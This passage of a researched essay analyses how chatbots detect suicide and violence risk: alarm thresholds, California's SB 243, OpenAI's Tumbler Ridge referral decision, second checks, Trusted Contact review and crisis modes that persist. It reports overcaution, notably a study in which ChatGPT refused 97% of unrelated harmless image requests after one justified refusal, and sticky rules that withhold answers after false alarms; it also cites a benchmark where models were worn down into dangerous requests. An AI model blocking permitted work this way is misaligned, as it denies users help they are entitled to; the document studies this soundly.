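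Others would say autonomy is a right that can't be traded against benefits. OpenAI's decision not to report self-harm to the police fits that view better than it fits the formula. The best argument for intervening is that a suicidal wish can pass, and the person may later be glad that someone stepped in. That argument supports responses the user can decline, and alerts to people the user chose in advance, much more strongly than it supports a police visit the user never agreed to.

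### California's SB 243

Laws can change a company's threshold by changing the consequences of each kind of mistake. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots but may well include general chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year.

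Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no penalty for a needless referral. If a company estimates that an unwanted banner costs it ten cents in lost goodwill and a missed referral costs it $1,000, its threshold is 0.10 ÷ 1,000.10, or about 0.01%. That is below the 0.05% base rate, so a company with no trigger would lose less money by putting a helpline under every message than by showing none. In practice few misses would lead to a successful claim, so the real incentive is weaker.

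A push towards more alarms is mostly reasonable when the response is as mild as giving a phone number. SB 243 doesn't require operators to tell relatives or the police, so it doesn't affect the thresholds for responses where a false alarm does more harm. Its weak point is the annual count of referrals, because a high number could mean either that a product has many users in crisis or that its trigger responds to song lyrics. The public could tell which if operators also had to report what share of a random sample of referrals were real cases.

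### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When a user threatens someone else, the argument from autonomy no longer applies, because the possible victim hasn't agreed to any risk. OpenAI refers such cases to the police, and its best-known decision not to refer one preceded a mass shooting.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged OpenAI to tell the Canadian authorities, according to Israel National News, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including five students at the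 town's secondary school, and then killed herself.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not referred the account because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had already loosened its criteria to allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps both the words "imminent and credible" and the more flexible criteria.

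The revision seems to have changed the kind of evidence OpenAI requires more than how likely harm must be. A plan with a target and a date is strong evidence, but a person can be dangerous without typing one out. A rule that requires a plan will miss that person, however worrying the other evidence is.

The outcome makes it seem clearer than it is that the old threshold was too high. Suppose a referral has a one in ten chance of stopping a shooting that would kill eight people, so B is 0.8 deaths. If a needless police visit is as bad as a hundredth of a death, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2%. The phrase "imminent and credible" suggests a much higher threshold. On these invented figures, OpenAI should report possible mass killers on quite weak suspicion, even though the same police visit might need 80% certainty when only the user is at risk.

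But mass killers are so rare that reaching even a 1.2% probability takes very strong evidence. If ten of 800 million users were going to commit such an attack, the evidence would have to be a million times as likely to come from one of them as from any other user. Several days of gun violence scenarios may not meet that standard, since some people write them as fiction. Referrals can also prevent more common crimes, such as the killing of a family member, and weaker evidence could be enough for those.

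The benefit of a referral in this case is uncertain too. Israel National News reports that police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Another report to police might have changed nothing, or it might have meant far more to officers who knew about the guns than to reviewers who had only the chats.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These mild responses evidently didn't stop her. When a product has given the same mild response hundreds of times, the repetition is evidence that should count towards the threshold for a stronger one.

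In October 2026, OpenAI announced steps between a refusal and a call to the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This last restriction sets the threshold at zero, which is defensible only if few people lose much by it, and historians and journalists may dispute that.

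OpenAI also disclosed more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. That is roughly one for every four million weekly users, based on the 2025 figure of 800 million, so referrals are still very rare. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot estimate the predictive value of the referrals.

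In one case OpenAI cited, a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son spent 54 days in custody after the company passed information to the FBI. He was released with an electronic bracelet and barred from approaching the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators saw only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have been a false alarm that led to an innocent man's detention.

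The courts may move the threshold for reporting users again. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in one federal court in California, including one brought by the province of British Columbia. The province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone. No court has applied that ruling to an AI company, and OpenAI replied in December 2026 that it has no such duty. If OpenAI loses, each missed threat will cost AI companies more, and they will probably report more users on weaker evidence.

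The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and referring threats and then did so carelessly. If a company risks liability only when it promises to look for danger, a cautious one might decide to look less.

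## Checking an alarm before acting on it

An alarm that is right 4.3% of the time justifies a caring question but not a message to a relative. A company needs more evidence before it contacts a relative, and it can get some by running a second test on the messages that set off the first. Doctors call this testing in series. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives the example of HIV, where a highly sensitive test finds everyone who may have the infection and a highly specific one then confirms who does. Only people with a positive first result take the second test, so it can be slower and more expensive.

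Some hospitals screen for suicide risk in this way. In *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, Cotter, Noor and colleagues (2026) analysed 76,924 screenings from one year at a US medical centre. Nurses asked patients four short questions, such as whether they had recently wished they were dead. If a patient said yes to any of them, the nurse asked a fifth question about current thoughts of suicide. About 3.6% of patients said yes to at least one of the first four, and 1.4% also said yes to the fifth. On medical wards, only patients who said yes to the fifth question got constant one-to-one observation.

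### What a second check adds

In a million messages, the trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 10,445 alarms, of which 450 are real. Suppose a second check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the trigger's. It confirms 405 of the 450 real cases and about 500 of the 9,995 false alarms, so the predictive value rises from 4.3% to about 45%. Multiplying the odds that an alarm is real by the check's likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, gives the same result.

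The share of real cases caught falls from 90% to 81% because the check wrongly dismisses 45 people. It is never run on the 50 the trigger missed. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that an insensitive first test worsens the results of the whole sequence, however good the second test is.

Of the 9,540 messages that the check dismisses, 45, or about 0.5%, are real cases. That is still nine times the base rate, and enough to justify a caring question under the thresholds assumed in the last section.

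### When both checks misread the same joke

Suppose someone writes that they'll jump out of the window if the printer jams again. If that sentence fools the trigger, it may well fool a second model that reads the same words. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula that allows for this. If f₁ and f₂ are the false alarm rates of the two tests,

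combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ + c

where c is the covariance of their errors on harmless cases. It is zero for independent errors and positive if the two tests tend to be wrong about the same cases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.21 across ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.07 between those models and leading commercial ones. The next table applies these correlations to the trigger and the check, with the number of real cases held at 405.

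| Correlation of errors | False alarms the check repeats | False alarms left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 500 | 45% |
| 0.07 | 20% | about 2,000 | 17% |
| 0.21 | 51% | about 5,050 | 7% |
| 0.44 (the maximum here) | 100% | 9,995 | 3.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.07 removes most of the gain. In the last row, the check confirms every false alarm and still dismisses some real cases, so it is worse than no check. The judges in the study did a different task and made far more errors than this trigger, so the correlations for a crisis classifier could be quite different.

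Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models gives about as much information as two independent ones, and that models beyond the fifth add almost nothing. Using a second model from another company may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok models that were each right 91% to 93% of the time.

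A company can measure how much its check adds by testing it on messages that have set off the trigger. A specificity of 95% on random messages is weak evidence of how well the check will recognize jokes that the first model has already mistaken for a crisis.

### Asking the user

The chatbot can get evidence that neither model had by asking the user. The person with the resignation letter knows whether they were talking about the job.

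The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale shows how to grade such questions. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, describe the short form, which asks about the past month in five steps:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself
3. thoughts about how to do it
4. some intention of acting on the thoughts
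5. a plan, and the intention to carry it out

A sixth question asks about suicide attempts and preparations, which this version limits to the past three months. A yes to only the first or second question counts as low risk, a yes to the third as moderate, and a yes to any of the last three as high. Interviewers skip questions three to five if the answer to the second is no.

Skipping questions saves time but can miss people at risk. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When they answered more detailed questions anyway, 46 of them (14%) reported having thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". A chatbot should therefore not treat one "no" as conclusive, though asking six questions of everyone who complains about a job would be excessive.

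Many people also deny suicidal thoughts they know they have. A review of 22 studies by psychologist Joseph Obegi found that about half of people with such thoughts deny them when a professional or researcher asks, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). If half would also deny them to a chatbot, and 1% of people without suicidal thoughts would say yes by mistake or as a joke, then a yes has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability after the alarm from 4.3% to 69%. A no has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the probability only to 2.2%, which is still 44 times the base rate.

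The 69% is the probability of suicidal thoughts of any kind, including a passing wish to be dead. Before doing anything drastic, the chatbot would need to ask about a method, intent and a plan.

The answers are also a poor guide to who will later die. Bjureberg and colleagues followed 18,684 patients from a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm. Thirteen died by suicide within a week, and only seven of them had reached the third step of the scale. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) covered 92,643 emergency patients. The screener had a sensitivity of 18% for suicide within 30 days, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only 11 deaths. It did better for self-harm, with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 97%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 18, the same as the check in the example, but the screener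 still misses nearly half of the people who later harm themselves.

*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of telling a clinic that they had no thoughts of self-harm. Many had no such thoughts when they filled in the form, and one said it "didn't take very long to change that". Others hid their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next.

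People may be more open with a chatbot than with a person. In one study that Obegi reviewed, nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them over the phone less than 24 hours later. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

People may become less open if answering yes has serious consequences. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey in which 70% of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences such as involuntary hospital treatment. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. A chatbot that asks should therefore respond to most yeses by talking and offering help, and be honest about what else could happen.

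### A second, slower model

The trigger has to read every message, so it must use little compute on each one. A second model reads only about 1% of them. Even if it uses 50 times as much compute per message, it adds only about half as much compute as the trigger already uses.

The extra money can pay for more context. The slower model can process the whole conversation, so if the user has been writing a crime novel for two hours, it can take that into account when interpreting an ambiguous sentence. It can also use notes from earlier chats. OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write its safety summaries, and in internal tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%.

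Those tests used difficult high-risk cases, so they show that context helps a model respond to real danger, but they don't measure how many false alarms context removes. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make a false alarm look confirmed, because the second model would treat the error as further evidence of danger.

### Human review in Trusted Contact

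A human reviewer may recognise a joke that both models misread. But people are slow, they can read only so many conversations, and the user may not want a stranger reading theirs. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which it began rolling out in May 2026, deals with all of these problems to some extent. OpenAI's launch post and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the process:

1. An adult user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Without an acceptance, the feature stays off.
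2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcripts from the chat.

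The order of the steps matters for privacy. OpenAI says human review happens only after the user has received the notice in the third step. A false alarm that gets this far still does some harm, because a stranger may read the conversation even if the contact is never told.

The contact is then another check on the alarm. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask the person directly about suicide and to call emergency services if the person is in immediate danger. A friend who knows the user has been miserable at work for months may understand the answer better than a reviewer. The sample message also says that the system may have misjudged what the person is feeling, which should make a mistaken notification less frightening.

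OpenAI has not published the automated flag's sensitivity or specificity, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, the number of notifications, or how often it meets the one-hour target. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Fewer people may sign up for the feature because it is hard to find. When a new user asked ChatGPT about it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never spoken to anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. Human review, however accurate, can't help them if they don't.

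### How many reviewers it takes

Without OpenAI's figures, we can only roughly estimate the workload. Suppose 1% of 800 million weekly users, or 8 million people, have a trusted contact. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, there are 12,000 real cases. If each review takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on reviews, one person can do 180 a week. The error rates below are per user per week, and each flagged user gets one review.

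| Trigger and check | Real cases reviewed | False alarms reviewed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity, no check | 10,800 | 79,880 | 504 |
| The same, with a check that repeats half of the false alarms | 9,720 | 39,940 | 276 |
| The same, with an independent check | 9,720 | 3,994 | 76 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity, no check | 10,800 | 7,988 | 104 |

In the first row, 88% of the conversations that reviewers read come from people who aren't in crisis. Those people lose privacy, and so many false alarms could cause alarm fatigue among the reviewers.

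The number of reviewers also limits how low the first threshold can be. A team of 50 could do 9,000 reviews a week, so the trigger could flag at most 0.11% of the 8 million users. That is less than the 0.15% with explicit signs, so even a perfect trigger would find more people than the team could review. The company would have to raise the threshold and leave some people in real danger unflagged, or hire more staff. It would also need spare capacity, because a team that is always busy can't keep to a one-hour target on a Sunday night with unusually many flags.

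The share of enrolled users that reviewers can check depends heavily on how many people sign up. If 0.1% of users had a trusted contact, the same 50 reviewers could check 1.1% of them each week. If everyone had one, they could check about one user in 89,000. Making the feature optional therefore keeps the number of reviews manageable, as well as protecting privacy. People who sign up may be at higher risk than average, in which case there would be more real cases to review, but a larger share of alarms would be correct.

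### When there is no time to check

A careful review could end after a suicide attempt, because someone in danger may have less than an hour. Several of the people interviewed about their suicide attempts had acted without planning, some of them after heavy drinking.

This is a good reason not to delay responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. In its next reply, the chatbot can ask what the person meant, give a crisis line and leave out details about methods, while a slower model or a reviewer considers any stronger response. Trusted Contact partly works this way, since ChatGPT encourages the user to contact the chosen person before any reviewer looks at the case.

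It is a weaker reason to send the notification without a check. Suppose notifying a contact the user chose in advance does four units of good in a real case and one unit of harm in a false alarm. Acting on all 10,445 alarms would do 1,800 units of good and 9,995 of harm. Acting only on those that an independent second check confirms would do 1,620 units of good and 500 of harm. Waiting for the check would still be better even if the delay destroyed two thirds of the good.

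A check is worth the delay only if its result could change the response. If the person with the resignation letter writes that they have just swallowed a packet of sleeping tablets, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance immediately. That advice would be right even if there were a fair chance they were joking.

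## How a crisis mode stays on

A language model keeps no memory between messages, so the chat software normally sends it the system prompt and the whole conversation with each new message. If the person with the resignation letter gets a guarded answer about sleeping tablets twenty minutes after their remark, the product has carried forward either the remark or the alarm it triggered. Products do this in several ways and often combine them.

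| What carries the mode forward | How it works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | The model rereads the disclosure and its own careful replies | A new chat, or editing the messages |
| Stored flag | The software records that an alarm occurred and acts on the record | Whatever reset the designers built |
| Inserted reminder | A classifier adds an instruction to the text the model reads | Removing the reminder, or a new chat |
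| Written rule | The system prompt tells the model to stay careful after a certain event | A new chat, unless the rule names an earlier end |
| Note between chats | The software gives the model a summary of earlier conversations | The note's expiry |

A mode latches if it stays on after the signal has gone, until something resets it. A stored flag latches by design, but old messages can have nearly the same effect unintentionally.

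### Earlier messages

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how long the conversation alone keeps a chatbot careful. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, without a system prompt or memory of other chats. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

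Every chatbot suggested outside help at first, but how long it kept doing so depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was still suggesting help after the tenth refusal in 99.3% of its conversations. After the subject changed, the chatbots suggested help again in 53.6% of all conversations. The rate was only 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's figure may partly reflect the test, because it had already suggested help about eleven times in each conversation.

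A chatbot can also drop the subject and return to it. Opus 5.5 brought up outside help again in 76% of its conversations after the user had moved on to castles, so a few ordinary replies don't show that the crisis mode has ended. The suggestion came back more often after more severe disclosures, in 68.4% of conversations that began with an intention to act and 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead. All of these disclosures were explicit, so the study can't show how long a chatbot stays careful after an ambiguous remark.

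A model's earlier replies in a conversation can keep it responding in the same way. Anthropic tested this effect by having newer Claude models take over, partway through, real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the conversation badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic's explanation for the effect is that a model takes the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it.

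These models date from 2025, and Anthropic doesn't separate conversations in which the older model was careless from those in which it was too cautious. The same tendency could presumably prolong a false alarm. A chatbot that has answered two complaints about work with a helpline number may answer a third the same way.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that an unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation made five of nine models significantly less likely to comply with a later request, and two others more likely to do so.

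Earlier messages can also loosen a mode, because the user's explanations become part of the same text. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 questions that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. The first answers supplied between 11% and 38% of the information the user needed. The total rose to between 37% and 75% if the user explained the purpose in later messages, but only to between 15% and 50% if the user just objected or rephrased the question.

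When users explained themselves, the worst reply in a conversation became more harmful by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points when they explained nothing. Still, if only the text keeps the model in crisis mode, the person with the resignation letter has a fair chance of ending it by adding "the job, I mean, I'm fine".

### Flags and reminders

If a user explains what they meant, a stored flag stays on unless the system is programmed to clear it. Anthropic uses a switch that stays on once triggered for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and AI development, though not for crises. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags such a request, a less capable model answers it, and the app stays on that model for the rest of the conversation. The user sees a notice and can switch back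 at any time. ChatGPT's router, by contrast, chooses a model separately for each message.

Switching back may not last, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and memory, and may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. Any trigger that reads the whole conversation can keep a mode on without a flag, because the same sentence sets it off each time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes similar routing for a newer model.

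A classifier can also add instructions to the text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (1 September 2026) lists six reminders that the company may send Claude when a classifier fires or another condition is met. They include an ethics reminder and a cybersecurity warning, but none of their names refers to suicide or self-harm. The reminder for long conversations goes at the end of the user's message and helps Claude keep to its instructions.

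The prompt also tells Claude that Anthropic never sends a reminder that loosens its restrictions. This is a sensible defence, since users can type fake reminders. But it means a reminder can make Claude more careful and can't make it less careful after a false alarm.

### The "violation state" in ChatGPT

The clearest measurement of a mode that outlasts its cause involves copyright, not a crisis. For *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations by hand on 14 November 2025 in ChatGPT's web interface, which listed the model as GPT-5.1. Thirty began with a watermarked photo from a property listing and a request to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, and then also refused to generate a clean version of the room. DeVilling next asked for four unrelated images, including a coffee cup and an abstract pattern, and for a short computer program. The ten control conversations contained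 only these last five requests.

After the refusals, ChatGPT turned down 116 of the 120 unrelated image requests (97%), compared with none of 40 in the control conversations. It wrote the program every time, so the block applied only to images. It turned down at least three of the four image requests in each of the 30 conversations, so the effect is not due to a few unusual chats.

DeVilling found no sign that the block weakened in the first ten minutes. Only starting a new chat reliably ended it. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier requests, but a model's account of why it refused is weak evidence of what the software did.

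The timing data are less reliable than the main result. When the refusals are grouped by time since the trigger, they add up to 117 instead of 116. The groups also cover all 120 requests, even though DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 conversations.

DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may have set a flag, or that the image filter may have read the whole conversation and connected the coffee cup with the copyrighted photo. DeVilling takes the lack of decay as support for a flag, but the text of a conversation doesn't fade in ten minutes either, so the lack of decay fits both explanations. The few successes fit the second explanation slightly better, since a simple flag should block everything.

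The controls also contained no photo, so the study can't show whether the refusals caused the block or the photo alone would have been enough. One person ran and classified all the conversations, on one product and on one day, and ChatGPT's crisis responses may work quite differently. Still, the study shows that after one justified refusal, a deployed chatbot can block a whole category of harmless requests, usually without telling the user how to end the block.

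### Claude's written rules

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains several rules that last for the rest of a conversation.

| What switches the rule on | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|
| Claude refuses a request for child-safety reasons | Claude treats every later request with extreme caution and refuses any that could facilitate grooming or harm to children |
| The user shows signs of disordered eating | Claude gives no precise figures, targets or step-by-step plans for food or exercise |
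| Claude declines to reproduce lyrics or a passage from a book | Claude also declines narrower or reworded versions |

The rules differ in how much help they withhold from someone who triggers them by mistake. After a child-safety refusal, Claude can still answer a question about tax. The eating rule is stricter within its subject because it applies even when the numbers would support a healthier goal. A marathon runner whom Claude misreads would get no numbers for race-day meals in that chat, and the rule doesn't cover what should happen if the runner clears up the misunderstanding.

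Two of these rules, on child safety and eating, are at least several months older. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that they were already in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. Under another rule in that prompt, if a minor showed an intention to sexualise themselves, Claude had to keep refusing to help with this even if the user later presented the request as innocent.

Under the September prompt's rule on self-harm, if a user has spoken of distress or a painful event and also asks about something that could be used for self-harm, such as medications, Claude should withhold the answer and talk about the distress instead. The rule sets no limit on the time between the mention of distress and the question. Read literally, it would deny the person with the resignation letter an answer about sleeping tablets, even if they had clearly been talking about their job.

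These rules store nothing. The model reads the rule at the start of the conversation and must then detect from the later text that the condition has been met, which it can fail to do. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. In tests without the prompt, it still tended to calculate calories for users who described restricting their food, mostly to persuade them to eat more.

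The prompt seems to help considerably. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without it (±14 points) and 94% with it (±7 points). The lasting rules can explain only part of this gain, because the prompt contains many other instructions about distress.

The published prompt is also incomplete. When Willison questioned Claude, it listed several unpublished blocks, including notes on its memory and tools for reading past chats. So outsiders can't tell from the published rules whether caution in one conversation affects the next.

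### Notes carried between chats

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are meant to carry caution from one chat to another. They are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but hasn't said how long. It consulted mental health experts on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account.

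A safety summary lasts longer than a restriction under Claude's written rules, but it applies more narrowly. When a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude limits what it says about diet for the rest of the chat. As far as the published prompt shows, that limit does not carry over to a new chat. A safety summary does carry over, but it is supposed to have no effect on a request for a cover letter or a recipe.

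OpenAI announced the summaries together with training that helps the model use context, and tested the changes on difficult cases.

| Type of danger | Improvement in safe responses within one long conversation | Improvement across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The gains within one conversation probably come from the training, because a note adds little to text the model can already read.

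In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance, higher than their 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most people, but the average could easily hide the effect on the few whose notes are wrong. The announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a note, whereas someone who writes "I'm fine" in the original chat can at least see the remark they are correcting.

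### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a trigger falsely fires on 0.1% of harmless messages. If the mode lasts for one reply, 0.1% of harmless messages get a crisis response. If it latches, every false alarm also affects the rest of the conversation. With f as the false alarm rate per message and independent errors, the chance that the mode is on at message i is 1 − (1 − f)ⁱ. Averaging this over a conversation of n messages gives the share that fall in the mode:

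share of messages in the mode = 1 − [(1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)ⁿ] ÷ n

When conversations are 100 messages long, 9.5% of them end up latched and 4.9% of all messages fall in the mode, about 49 times as many as without latching. A false alarm is about equally likely at any point, so on average it puts roughly half of the conversation in the mode.

| Messages in the conversation | Harmless conversations latched by the end | Harmless messages in the mode |
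|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 39% | 21% |

People who use a chatbot most, such as programmers who stay in one chat all day, would be most likely to end up in a crisis mode by mistake.

Because one false alarm can keep a latched mode on for the rest of a conversation, errors should be counted per conversation rather than per message. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 conversations, each 100 messages long, contain a real crisis. If the trigger catches all 5 but also latches by mistake in about 95 others, the mode would be right in only one in 20 of the conversations where it latches.

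In practice, errors cluster in certain conversations, as in the earlier example of the crime novelist. The next table keeps the overall false alarm rate at 0.1% of messages but concentrates the false alarms in fewer conversations, each 100 messages long.

| Where the false alarms occur | Conversations latched by the end | Messages in the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| In 10% of conversations, on 1% of their messages | 6.3% | 3.7% |
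| In 1% of conversations, on 10% of their messages | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Clustering reduces total harm because a second false alarm changes nothing once the mode has latched. But the people affected are much worse off. In the last row, a novelist would get a crisis response to 10% of their messages without latching and 91% with it. A company that looked only at the overall figure might think clustering had mostly solved the problem.

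A crisis mode can also make successive alarms correlated. If the trigger's input is the whole conversation, it includes the chatbot's own replies about helplines, which may make the next alarm more likely.

False alarms matter even more when they leave notes that carry over between chats. If this trigger wrote a note that lasted four weeks, and a user with no suicidal thoughts sent 100 messages a week, the chance that at least one false note was active at any given time would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. To keep that chance below 0.1%, the trigger could make no more than about one error in 400,000 messages. OpenAI presumably requires much stronger evidence before it creates a safety summary, but it hasn't published an error rate.

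How long a response continues also affects whether it is worth giving. A brief mention of support had a threshold of 0.1%, assuming it does 1,000 times as much good in a real case as harm in a false alarm. If the chatbot makes the same mention 50 times and the repeats help nobody, the harm is 50 times as large. The threshold rises to 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%, so an alarm that is right 4.3% of the time no longer justifies the response.

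### The case for latching

A chatbot that leaves crisis mode too soon can fail to recognise a dangerous request. Suppose people in crisis are ten times as likely as others to ask about sleeping tablets. When an average user asks, the probability of a crisis rises from 0.05% to only 0.5%. If the remark about wanting it all to stop has already set off the alarm, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises from 4.3% to 31%. Under the thresholds assumed earlier, withholding details about methods is justified above 2%, so the chatbot would withhold them only if it still took the remark into account.

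The twenty harmless minutes in between are weak evidence that the danger has passed. Someone in crisis may still need to finish a letter, and someone whom the chatbot has just refused may change the subject before asking again.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a man who told a companion chatbot about his plans for suicide. The content filter interrupted only once, at the 18th turn. No crisis mode stayed on afterwards, and the conversation carried on as before.

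Models also give way under pressure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, measured how often a model that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out. This happened after 8% of refusals with Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% with Mistral Large 3. The test involved deliberate attempts to wear the model down, which most people in crisis don't make. But a rule or flag that stays in place after the first refusal would help in both situations.

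These arguments support remembering the disclosure more than they support repeating the response. Withholding details about dangerous quantities doesn't affect an innocent user unless they ask for them, so the chatbot can keep doing so for a long time. A banner or a worried tone, however, gets in the user's way in every reply. The chatbot could therefore return to the second paragraph of the resignation letter in its usual manner and still interpret the question about tablets with the earlier disclosure in mind.

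## How quickly real risk falls

How long a chatbot should remember a disclosure depends on how long the danger lasts. A strong intention to die often passes within hours, but for months, and sometimes years, the person remains more likely than others to have another crisis.

### Suicidal thoughts within a day

Most older studies asked people about their suicidal thoughts over the past month or year, which can't show how those thoughts change within a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) sent smartphone surveys four times a day, four to eight hours apart, to 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. Participants rated their wish to kill themselves, their intention to do so and their ability to resist. In the first group, 29% of ratings differed from the previous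 one by at least one standard deviation of that person's own ratings, as did 28% in the second.

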